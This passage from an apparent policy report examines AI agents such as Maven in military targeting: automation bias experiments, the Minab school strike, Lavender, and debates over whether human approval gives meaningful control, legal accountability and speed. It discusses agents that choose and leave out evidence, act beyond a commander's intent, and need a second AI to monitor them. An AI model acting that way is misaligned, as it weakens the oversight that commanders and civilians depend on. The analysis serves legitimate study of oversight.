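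| Independent information | The officer checks whether a bridge is open on a map that the agent maintains |
| Competence | The officer has never planned a convoy, because the agent has always done it |
| Freedom to refuse | The commander has promised a brigade its fuel by dawn, and whoever refuses must explain the delay |

Independent information may be the hardest of the four to keep. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn of a feedback loop in which staff judge an operation's result with the same data that led to it. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a damage report based on that database will show a destroyed barracks. Annett and Giordano also argue that people gradually turn from decision-makers into supervisors as operations speed up and the machine ranks and filters what they see. The essay offers no experiment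 to support this, but other researchers have tested parts of their argument.

To improve commanders' competence, Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend that Danish commanders learn how developers trained and tested a system and what its risks are. Commanders would then know how often the system is wrong, but not whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

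How free an officer is to refuse depends on what happens to officers who do. Refusing causes a delay that a superior notices at once, while a bad approval may not be discovered for months, if ever. An officer under pressure therefore has a reason to approve doubtful cases even when the rules allow refusal.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all of them had instruments that were always right. When the aid did not report a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, even though the instruments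 contradicted it.

Trained professionals make similar mistakes with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, while the doctors who received sound advice scored about 85%. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the bad advice lowered scores by about 24 percentage points on the cases where it appeared. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI, so training didn't fully protect them.

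A little knowledge of AI may even increase automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the former Pentagon official Horowitz and his co-author Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also affected how much people relied on it. An armed force that gives its officers a short course and tells them the software is very good could therefore increase their automation bias, though the participants in this study were members of the public.

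None of these experiments involved real strikes. Officers have more training in their task than students do in flying, and much more reason to be careful. But they also work tired, against an enemy trying to deceive them, and may have to approve hundreds of cases in a row. The experiments are good evidence that people often miss a machine's errors, but they can't be used to predict how many bad targets a particular headquarters would approve.

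Other experiments have found ways to reduce these errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer of them when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. A headquarters that judges its officers mainly by how many targets they clear would give them a different incentive. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that interrupt people, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a unit that can redesign its own workflow may well remove them.

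Greater accuracy can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. In 2024, Maven reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Newer versions are presumably better. A person who checks a hundred labels at 60% accuracy will find about forty mistakes and learn to be suspicious. If accuracy rises to 99%, there will be about one mistake to find, and someone who approves everything without looking will almost always be right.

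An organisation could measure how well human approval works as a check by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. The catch rate would be far more informative than the share of recommendations that officers approve, because a high approval rate could mean either that the agent is good or that nobody is really checking.

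### How much time a reviewer has

The US reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets since the war began, which he presented as a success (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). That averages at least 170 targets a day, so the first day was far busier than most.

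Suppose twenty people each spend an entire 12-hour shift reviewing targets, for a total of 14,400 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that one officer, working the same hours, must also approve every target personally.

| Targets per day | Review time per target, 20 people | Time per target, one officer |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 85 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 43 seconds |
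| 5,000 | 3 minutes | 9 seconds |

These figures come from different settings, so the table doesn't describe any real headquarters. The team of twenty is from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, the 170 and the 1,000 are from the Iran war, and the 5,000 is a hypothetical rate for a faster system. Far more than twenty people worked on the war. Stanley mentions hundreds using Maven at the same time. But they had other work too, and a target that needs a lawyer, an intelligence analyst and a weapons planner takes three people's time.

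A headquarters can't solve the problem in the last column by hiring more analysts. If the rules reserve approval for one commander, that commander has less time for each target as the analysts produce more. The commander then has to trust the staff or delegate the power to approve.

Staff choose many fixed targets, such as bases, long before a war, so they may have studied a building for hours even if a commander later approves it in seconds. A high rate on the first day is therefore less alarming, as long as the earlier work is still correct.

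Stanley's statement also gives two quite different accounts of how much time the tools save. It says they cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere that they cut the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. The seconds may refer to a single step, such as matching a target with a weapon, and the hours to the whole job of coordination. If the whole process took seconds, nobody would have time to check anything.

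### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same total and attributes the attack to two American cruise missiles. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that an official had told NPR that a preliminary US assessment found the US at fault.

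The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. According to Defense One, the preliminary investigation found that a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had apparently missed the change. Yet satellite images that The Washington Post (2026) analysed with experts show separate entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The DIA may have missed the change partly because the base was naval. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on missiles and on other countries, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

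A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the assessment as early as 2019, yet officials kept revalidating the school as a military target. Human approval therefore failed repeatedly over several years. Nobody has explained publicly what the reviewers looked at. If they mainly consulted the existing record, they would have repeated its mistake.

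Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that senior commanders bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

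The commanders evidently had the authority to wait and knew that some of their information was old, but they lacked time, or thought they did. It would help to know how many other targets carried the same warning. Staff could have rechecked a few in an afternoon, but if there were thousands, a commander would have had little idea where to look first, and most of those targets may have been genuine.

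AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, and that officials thought a common human error was more likely. In October, Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review who described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg report, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. The sources said some US Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

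These accounts are partly compatible. People failed to update a record, and Maven then apparently passed on the mistake. The accounts differ on whether the software made people less likely to catch it. Neither describes an agent that chose the school by itself, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His view fits the other accounts, but it offers little reassurance, because the approval did not prevent the attack on the school.

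Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step, and that Central Command apparently failed to check the DIA's record against data from the agency that handles satellite imagery. The usual process also includes a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. Either the school was missing from that list or nobody checked the target against it.

Speed can be only part of the explanation, since the record had been wrong for about a decade and earlier reviewers had plenty of time. A slower staff would also have approved the target if it never looked at a recent picture. One look at an image of the playground might have revealed the error, but speed seems to have removed the last good opportunity to catch it when the commanders decided not to recheck old intelligence.

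Another possible check was also missing. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon has shut down most of its civilian protection work. These specialists would have been useful because their job was to look for civilians, while most others in the process were looking for targets.

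### What the Pentagon has disclosed since

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. An officer from outside Central Command then investigated and submitted findings in April. In July the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators asked for the complete report and a public version by 20 July. President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

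Cohen reports that the Pentagon had also not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a noteworthy strike. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But one of Cohen's sources said senior leaders didn't want a repeat of what had happened about a year earlier. In 2025 the DIA had assessed that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted the president, and the agency's director later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his removal, it may make analysts hesitate to report bad news.

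The secrecy also affects people who are still approving targets. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They probably spoke at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses at that hearing came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing gave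 Congress informed criticism but not the military's response.

### Lavender and Gospel

The war in Gaza led to a similar dispute about two Israeli systems. Broadly, Gospel proposes buildings as targets and Lavender proposes people. Trabucco and Larsen explain that Gospel combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to help commanders choose targets quickly, while Lavender analyses patterns of behaviour to help identify fighters.

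The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission included in the record of its hearing. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its wide use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

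If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target was male would catch the women among them, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, but not a man whom the system had confused with somebody else. The officer had a few seconds, checked for one kind of mistake and had no real opportunity to find others, but his approval would still have counted as a human decision.

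The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is legitimate. It had earlier said that Gospel makes recommendations to an analyst, and that the aim is for them to match what a person would have identified.

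Both sides agree that people approved the targets, but they disagree about what Lavender produced and how carefully people checked its output. The rules the military cites don't establish that busy officers followed them, and six anonymous officers are too few to establish how common 20-second reviews were. The Brennan Center cites media investigations which found that Israeli forces didn't sufficiently corroborate AI recommendations, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected would do much to settle the disagreement.

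### Whether people do better without AI

People have approved terrible targets without any AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had mislocated a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have protected the embassy still had its old address. As in Minab, the people who approved the strike trusted an outdated map or record.

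The old way of working also made people miss things. Stanley describes analysts who watched drone video for sixteen hours a day, and others who had to move between eight unconnected screens. It is hard to check carefully at the end of a shift like that. Software that gathers the evidence in one place could give officers more time to think about it and show them recent images that would otherwise have stayed in another agency's files.

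Minab in some ways supports the case for this kind of tool. According to CNN's sources, the software flagged the old intelligence and people overrode it. A better version could compare each target record with the latest satellite images and point out a new wall or a playground. Even a simple program could block a strike request until somebody confirmed the target from a recent image. Commanders would sometimes need to bypass that rule in an emergency, but the system could record who did so and why, and require a second officer to agree.

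Such tools help only if the headquarters spends some of the time they save on checking. Suppose a team needs fifty minutes to prepare a target and ten to review it, and software cuts the preparation to five. The team could then review each target for half an hour and still handle almost twice as many as before. Or it could keep the ten-minute review and handle four times as many. In wartime the second choice is tempting, because a commander can count the extra targets but not the mistakes that a longer review would have prevented.

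## Judgment, law and responsibility when an agent prepares the decision

An officer with plenty of time to review a target may still see only the information an agent selected. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that some agents take over so much of the judgment that final human approval is little more than "window-dressing".

If Davidovic is right, a commander could follow every rule about human approval without exercising the judgment those rules require. The law of war adds a practical difficulty because it gives people the duty to check a target and punishes people for war crimes, even when an agent has done most of the preparation.

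### The hostage in the truck

Davidovic concentrates on data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and other sources into one picture. In her example, a commander thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent, in plain language, to find out which. Older systems needed programmers to define such a goal in advance, but an agent built on a language model can start at once. It searches the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and reports which truck probably holds the hostage.

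Four features make agents good at this work. The table applies them to the trucks.

| Feature | How it could help the search | What the agent decides instead of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent sends another drone when the pictures are unclear | Whether the evidence is good enough, and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | It takes a patch of blue for clothing and not a tarpaulin | What the evidence means |
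| Setting sub-goals | It divides the search into steps and reorders them as the trucks move | What the commander's order requires in practice |
| Memory | It recalls that shade changed the colours in an earlier search | Which past experience matters now |

Davidovic's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents are useful for data fusion because they take initiative, interpret, set sub-goals and remember.
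2. These features move judgment from people to the system.
3. Data fusion largely explains why one target was struck and not another.
4. Policy requires human judgment that helps to explain and justify the outcome.
5. Therefore a person who only approves the result does not supply the judgment that policy requires.

The fourth premise is Davidovic's own reading of the policies, since governments have not agreed on what "human judgment" means. Governments and the scholars who advise them want human judgment for different reasons, such as safety, human dignity and being able to hold someone responsible. Davidovic looks for a minimum that would serve all of these purposes, and suggests that human judgment must be among the first things we would mention if someone asked why the outcome happened.

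Suppose the commander attacks the other trucks and kills the hostage, who was in one of them. Most people would say the hostage died because the agent misread a patch of blue. The commander did approve the attack, but that approval doesn't explain why the agent picked the wrong truck.

Davidovic objects to only some military AI, and she accepts that human judgment can reduce the risk from simpler tools, such as software that recognises objects for an attack drone. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted language-model agents for data fusion. But she cites the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which called for agents in battle management. Agent Network, the project announced in that strategy, closely matches the kind of agent she had in mind.

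### Three objections

One objection is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) defends a version of this view. He argues that people can control a system as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and that less control in one role requires more in another. His example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming fire. In automatic mode, it applies criteria that engineers wrote after studying data on possible threats, so the engineers have in effect made the decision in advance.

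Davidovic replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and draws on its own memory can stray too far from what its developers intended. Her reply is convincing for an agent that accepts almost any order, because no engineer decided in advance how to recognise this particular hostage. It is much weaker for C-RAM, which has one narrow job. DiNapoli adds that people can learn how a system behaves by testing it extensively, even if they can't trace its inner workings. That is true if the system behaves in the field as it did in testing, but this is hard to establish for an agent that has memory and chooses its own sources.

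Davidovic thinks that genuine oversight of an agent while it works would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment, but that the agent processes far too much for a person to follow. People would need a second AI to monitor the first. They would then be judging whether the monitoring software worked, which takes a different skill from judging whether there is a hostage in a truck.

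DiNapoli answers this kind of worry by comparing the supervisor to a conductor, who can control an orchestra without playing every instrument. Unlike a conductor, who can hear a wrong note, an officer reading an agent's summary may have no sign that the agent left out an important report. DiNapoli's example of good supervision is an operator who corrects a drone swarm after immediate feedback on what the drones have done. In targeting, that feedback can come after a strike has already killed people.

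The most obvious objection is that a person still makes the final decision to attack. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who relies on evidence from a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor brings charges. We would explain the mistake by the missing video, even though the prosecutor made the final decision.

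This comparison shows that a person can decide carefully and still be wrong because of what someone else left out. The prosecutor still exercised judgment, since she had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient and could have asked about an alibi. We usually accept that prosecutors rely on the police, but we require the police to hand over evidence and punish officers who hide it. Nobody can punish an agent, so the comparison supports the worry about blame better than it supports the claim that the person making the final decision exercises no judgment.

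### Narrow permissions and narrow tasks

Davidovic's argument depends most on the premise that data fusion largely explains why one target was struck rather than another. If human judgment explained most of the outcome, it would matter less that an agent had taken over some of the work.

Whether the premise is true depends on what we want explained. The agent's reading of the cameras explains why the commander spared one truck and attacked another, but not why the commander was willing to attack at all while a hostage was somewhere in the convoy. Most strikes involve both kinds of judgment, and Davidovic's test doesn't specify how much of the explanation must come from people. The premise is therefore most convincing when the only real uncertainty is about what or who the target is, which is often the case when an armed force is looking for people who hide among civilians.

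Narrower permissions weaken the premise only if they also limit the agent's choice of evidence. Suppose the agent may use only four named cameras and must show the commander every frame that contains any blue, along with pictures of the trucks it ruled out. The commander can then see that the blue patch is a tarpaulin, and if the commander attacks anyway, human judgment clearly explains the attack. An agent that can search ten thousand reports but can't send orders also has narrow permission to act, but it can still discard the one report that matters, so Davidovic's argument applies to it almost in full.

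The agent with four cameras would be less useful, because much of the appeal of agents is that they can search where nobody thought to look. An armed force could reasonably accept that loss for lethal strikes and give agents more freedom to choose evidence for supply planning.

Davidovic goes too far when she writes that a language model would have to interpret even explicit rules about when to consult a person. Ordinary software can enforce the precise ones, as she seems to accept later when she recommends building parts of the control loop that no language model interprets. But no one can write a precise rule for "ask me if the evidence is ambiguous", which is probably the instruction a commander would most want an agent to follow.

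### What the law of war requires

The main written rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The US never joined it, but the basic duties also bind countries outside the treaty as customary law. They are:

- *Distinction.* Attackers must direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives, and never against civilians as such.
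- *Proportionality.* They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- *Precautions.* They must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, choose methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a building such as a school or house is not in military use.

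The treaty places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff who prepare a strike as well as the commander who approves it. If an agent replaces the staff, the duty falls on the remaining people, not the agent, and they have more to verify with fewer colleagues. The treaty also requires attackers choosing between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. An officer can only compare the targets on the list, so an agent that leaves out the safer one can make this duty impossible to fulfil, and no one may notice.

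In the truck example, if the agent is 70% sure that the hostage is in the third truck, there is a 30% chance that the hostage is in one of the others. The law doesn't specify what percentage counts as doubt. Somebody has to judge whether another drone flight could reduce the uncertainty, and whether the military gain from destroying the other trucks justifies the remaining risk. The 70% figure is useful only if the agent is right about 70% of the time when it gives that figure.

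Some writers think an AI could follow these rules better than people do. DiNapoli finds it easy to imagine a system that weighs more factors than a person, faster and more accurately. He wants human control mainly because he thinks people on one side of a war should recognise the humanity of those on the other. He imagines an autonomous drone that waits until a group of fighters has reached a quieter street, then fires and kills several civilians. One block later, there would have been no civilians nearby. DiNapoli thinks the drone obeyed the law but that a person might have waited. However, waiting one more block was arguably a feasible precaution, in which case the drone broke the law. His example may show the difficulty of programming the word "feasible" more than a difference between law and mercy.

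### The reasonable commander

A commander who kills civilians by mistake has not necessarily committed a crime. As Trabucco and Larsen explain, courts judge attacks by what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time. A tribunal at Nuremberg found the German general Lothar Rendulic not guilty for destruction he had ordered, because he gave the order based on his judgment of the information he had. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

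Trabucco and Larsen argue that this standard requires a commander to disregard a system that keeps making errors, and to stop using it as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if senior leaders have ordered staff to use it. They recognise that a commander often can't find out how an AI reached a recommendation, which makes reasonable doubt harder to form.

Agents make it less clear what information was "available". If an agent read a report that families had moved into a building and left it out of its summary, the headquarters had the information but the commander didn't know about it. The commander could claim to have acted reasonably on the summary, but a prosecutor could reply that a reasonable commander would have asked what the agent had left out, especially if the software offered a way to check. Expectations may also rise as the tools improve. Trabucco and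 Larsen expect a growing demand for certainty, which could make some commanders too cautious and others too reliant on the software.

### When a commander answers for others

A commander who orders a war crime is directly responsible for it. A commander can also be guilty for failing to stop or punish a crime by somebody else, which lawyers call command responsibility. ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a legal summary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists what a prosecutor has to show:

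- the commander had authority over a subordinate
- the commander knew, or should have known, that the subordinate was committing a crime or was about to
- the commander was able to prevent it
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Command responsibility depends less on formal rank than on "effective control", the actual ability to prevent and punish crimes. The ICRC stresses that it is not strict liability, which would make commanders guilty whatever they knew or did.

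*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) applies the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous systems. It argues that a person's control over such a system resembles a commander's control over soldiers, because the commander can withdraw or replace the system and limit where and when it operates.

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between a weapon and a subordinate. She points out that commanders can withdraw or replace any weapon, even a rifle, so having that power over a weapon doesn't make it a subordinate. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten to punish them, but neither is true of a machine. Command responsibility also requires somebody else to have committed a complete crime, including the criminal state of mind, which a machine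 lacks. Blaming the human operator may not solve the problem, because an operator who didn't intend or foresee the unlawful attack may not have committed a crime either.

Spadaro's view seems right about current law. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, refers to crimes "committed by forces" under a commander's control, and it would be strange to call a computer program a force. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, describe an AI that exceeds its commander's intent as "insubordination by algorithm". The phrase captures what a commander might feel, but software cannot commit the offence of insubordination because it has no duty to obey.

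Spadaro writes about autonomous weapons, but an agent that only prepares decisions is not obviously a weapon. It can't injure anybody by itself, so it may escape the legal review that the treaty requires for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. DiNapoli notes that the US carries out such reviews as policy but sees no legal obligation to review new methods. A commander knows roughly what an ordinary shell will do, but an agent interprets orders, chooses evidence and may send a drone to look for more, much as a junior officer would.

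Legally, an AI agent is an object, but it does work that armies used to give to people, whom they could train, question and punish. Rules for weapons mainly cover the effects of an attack and can leave out how the target was chosen. That choice does fall under the rules for subordinates, but those were written for people.

### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) imagine an AI that marks a shelter for displaced families as a weapons store because of the building's size, heat and activity. Missiles destroy the shelter within minutes. The officer who approved the strike believed the AI, the commander had no particular reason to distrust it, and the developers never intended anyone to attack a shelter. Each of them may lack the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires.

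Philosophers write about a responsibility gap, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes as a situation in which people and AI share the work in a way that obscures who is responsible. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller thinks the problem is overstated and compares mistakes by autonomous weapons with mistakes by people. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to Heller and defends the worry about a gap, which it defines as the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible when they had little or no control over a weapon's choice of targets.

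Heller's comparison is useful because honest mistakes in war often go unpunished even when no AI is involved. The Rendulic ruling, for example, protects a general who misjudged the situation himself. An agent changes the staff work that comes before the commander's decision. If a human analyst ignored a report, an investigator can find that analyst, ask why, and discipline or retrain them. If an agent ignored it, the investigator may find that all the people involved did their jobs.

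When an agent prepares a decision, governments can settle in advance who answers for the result. Navies commonly hold a captain accountable when a ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep. Countries discussing autonomous weapons at the UN have affirmed that such systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a similar American position, that people must keep full responsibility for lethal decisions.

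Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, so they may not lawfully use a system in a situation where they can't reliably understand it. If they do, the chain of command that authorised its use is to blame. On this view there is often no gap in responsibility, because the wrongful act was the decision to deploy the agent. Filler also argues that AI may even make it easier to hold commanders to account, because it can record the options they rejected.

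Filler's argument works well when the commander had some warning that the agent was unreliable, but less well when the agent passed its tests and then failed in a way nobody expected. A log helps establish the facts in either case, but Annett and Giordano point out that tracing a recommendation to its data doesn't justify the attack. An investigator still has to ask whether a person had a good reason to act on the recommendation.

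The kind of responsibility a rule creates also matters. A captain who loses a ship may be removed from command without going to prison. It can be fair to remove a commander, or to require a state to pay compensation, without proving that anyone meant to do wrong. It would be much less fair to convict someone of a war crime without that proof. Making states responsible by rule therefore closes much of the gap for victims who need compensation and an official admission, but it doesn't make any individual guilty of a crime.

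Scharf and Bazzy want courts to go further by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" and extending command responsibility to developers, procurement officers and operators as well as military commanders. They prefer this to strict liability. But a developer often has no effective control over a model in use, as Anthropic's court evidence about Claude showed. Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal is more promising. It would make people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. A commander who keeps using an agent after repeated warnings could be guilty under that rule even if the law does not treat the agent as a subordinate.

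### Bans, review standards and assigned responsibility

Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use some agents for data fusion in lethal operations, but she rejects a ban as unrealistic because agents are already spreading. That political judgment doesn't show that a ban would be wrong. A broad ban would also be hard to define, since combining two radar tracks of the same aircraft is data fusion too. A government could more easily justify banning agents that both choose the evidence and nominate people as targets. Other countries would struggle to verify even this narrower ban, because an armed force can change what an agent does by updating its software.

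Davidovic recommends better testing, stronger technical safeguards and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, rather than a ban. She also warns governments against relying mainly on human approval where it can't work. This is sensible, but whoever decides whether to approve a particular strike still needs to know what counts as a proper review.

DiNapoli proposes that control is meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. He imagines an analyst who writes a careful request for ten priority targets. If not even the developers understand how the AI produces its list, he argues, the analyst's control is an illusion. Operators don't need to understand the code, but somebody has to know how the system behaves. DiNapoli's standard is a better test than whether a person clicked "approve", though an officer would still need more specific instructions.

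In a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army site, a commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. No published Australian doctrine sets the standard for that decision, so the commander has to improvise.

The Cove suggests that units try out several measures, including a second approving officer for riskier strikes and a warning label on recommendations from a recently updated model. The legal officer would also ask five questions. The most important is whether the headquarters can identify the target as lawful from evidence independent of the AI, which is close to what Davidovic thinks is missing. But an officer with thirty seconds has only six for each question. A review standard can only work if officers may let the opportunity pass when they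 can't answer, and The Cove reminds them that they can say no.

Armed forces could add a legal review of the agent itself before using it. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has proposed extending weapons reviews to decision-support systems that influence attacks. Trabucco and Larsen think the normal purchasing process could address many of her concerns, perhaps with its own form of legal review. The Cove recommends that Australia repeat the review when the underlying model changes.

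Governments could also assign responsibility for each part of the work before deployment. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends an AI drone to attack a man aged thirty to forty wearing a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. Who is responsible depends on what caused the death.

| What went wrong | Who may be responsible |
|---|---|
| Many men in the area wore blue hats, or the real target had no hat | The commander and the intelligence staff |
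| The drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one | The people who designed and tested it |
| The drone could never tell blue from yellow, and nobody told the commander | The people who trained its operators |

Assigning responsibilities in advance is more practical than asking afterwards who had "control". For a planning agent, an armed force could name one person who answers for the accuracy of its data, another for approving its model and a third for each target. *Command Responsibility* (2021) suggests drawing on commanders' existing duties, including the duty to investigate when an autonomous weapon does something unexpected. Spadaro likewise thinks the doctrine of command responsibility can help define what superiors must do to prevent war crimes, even though the machine is not their subordinate. Such duties would give commanders a reason to examine an agent's near misses before a mistake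 kills someone.

Holding someone responsible can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who has to approve an agent's targets but can't see its sources would be in that position. The person who answers for the agent's data should therefore be able to inspect everything it left out and suspend its use until a fault is corrected.

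## Speed and escalation

Human approval, legal advice and independent evidence take time, and an enemy may leave no time for them. People who want agents to have more authority argue that a force that waits for permission can lose a ship, a battle or a war. This argument is good for some kinds of defence, but it weakens as an agent's task gets broader. If both sides let agents act, a crisis could grow before any leader understood it.

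### When there is no time to ask

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile skimming the waves 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives in 100 seconds, and at 900 metres a second it arrives in 33. If ten of the faster missiles come at once, an officer who approves each shot separately has about three seconds per missile. Requiring approval would also rarely change the decision to fire, since hardly anyone would choose to let a missile through.

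An approval step also fails when an agent can't reach the person who has to approve. An enemy can jam radio links or destroy a headquarters, and if every agent must stop when it loses contact, jamming will stop them all. If fighting breaks out ahead of a convoy while the officer in charge is out of contact, an agent that has to wait for permission to reroute it may leave the drivers on a dangerous road.

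Some writers add that a rival who delegates more will act first and win. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a hypothetical war between armies that have artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can) and predicts that a side that slows down to let people intervene will have its forces "shattered". This is a scenario rather than evidence, and it assumes that the faster side also makes good decisions, such as attacking the right targets.

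In most operations, an army can get most of the time savings from an agent while keeping human approval. Suppose staff need six hours to prepare a strike and ten minutes to approve it. If an agent cuts preparation to six minutes, the total falls from 370 minutes to 16. Dropping approval would save only ten more minutes. But approval would now take up most of the total time, so commanders would probably face more pressure to drop it.

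A commander can decide in advance what an agent may do alone if it loses its communications link. The convoy agent might be allowed to turn back or use any road on an approved list, but not to take another unit's trucks. This works for events the commander foresaw. In any other situation, the agent has to stop or guess what the commander would want.

### Ship and missile defences

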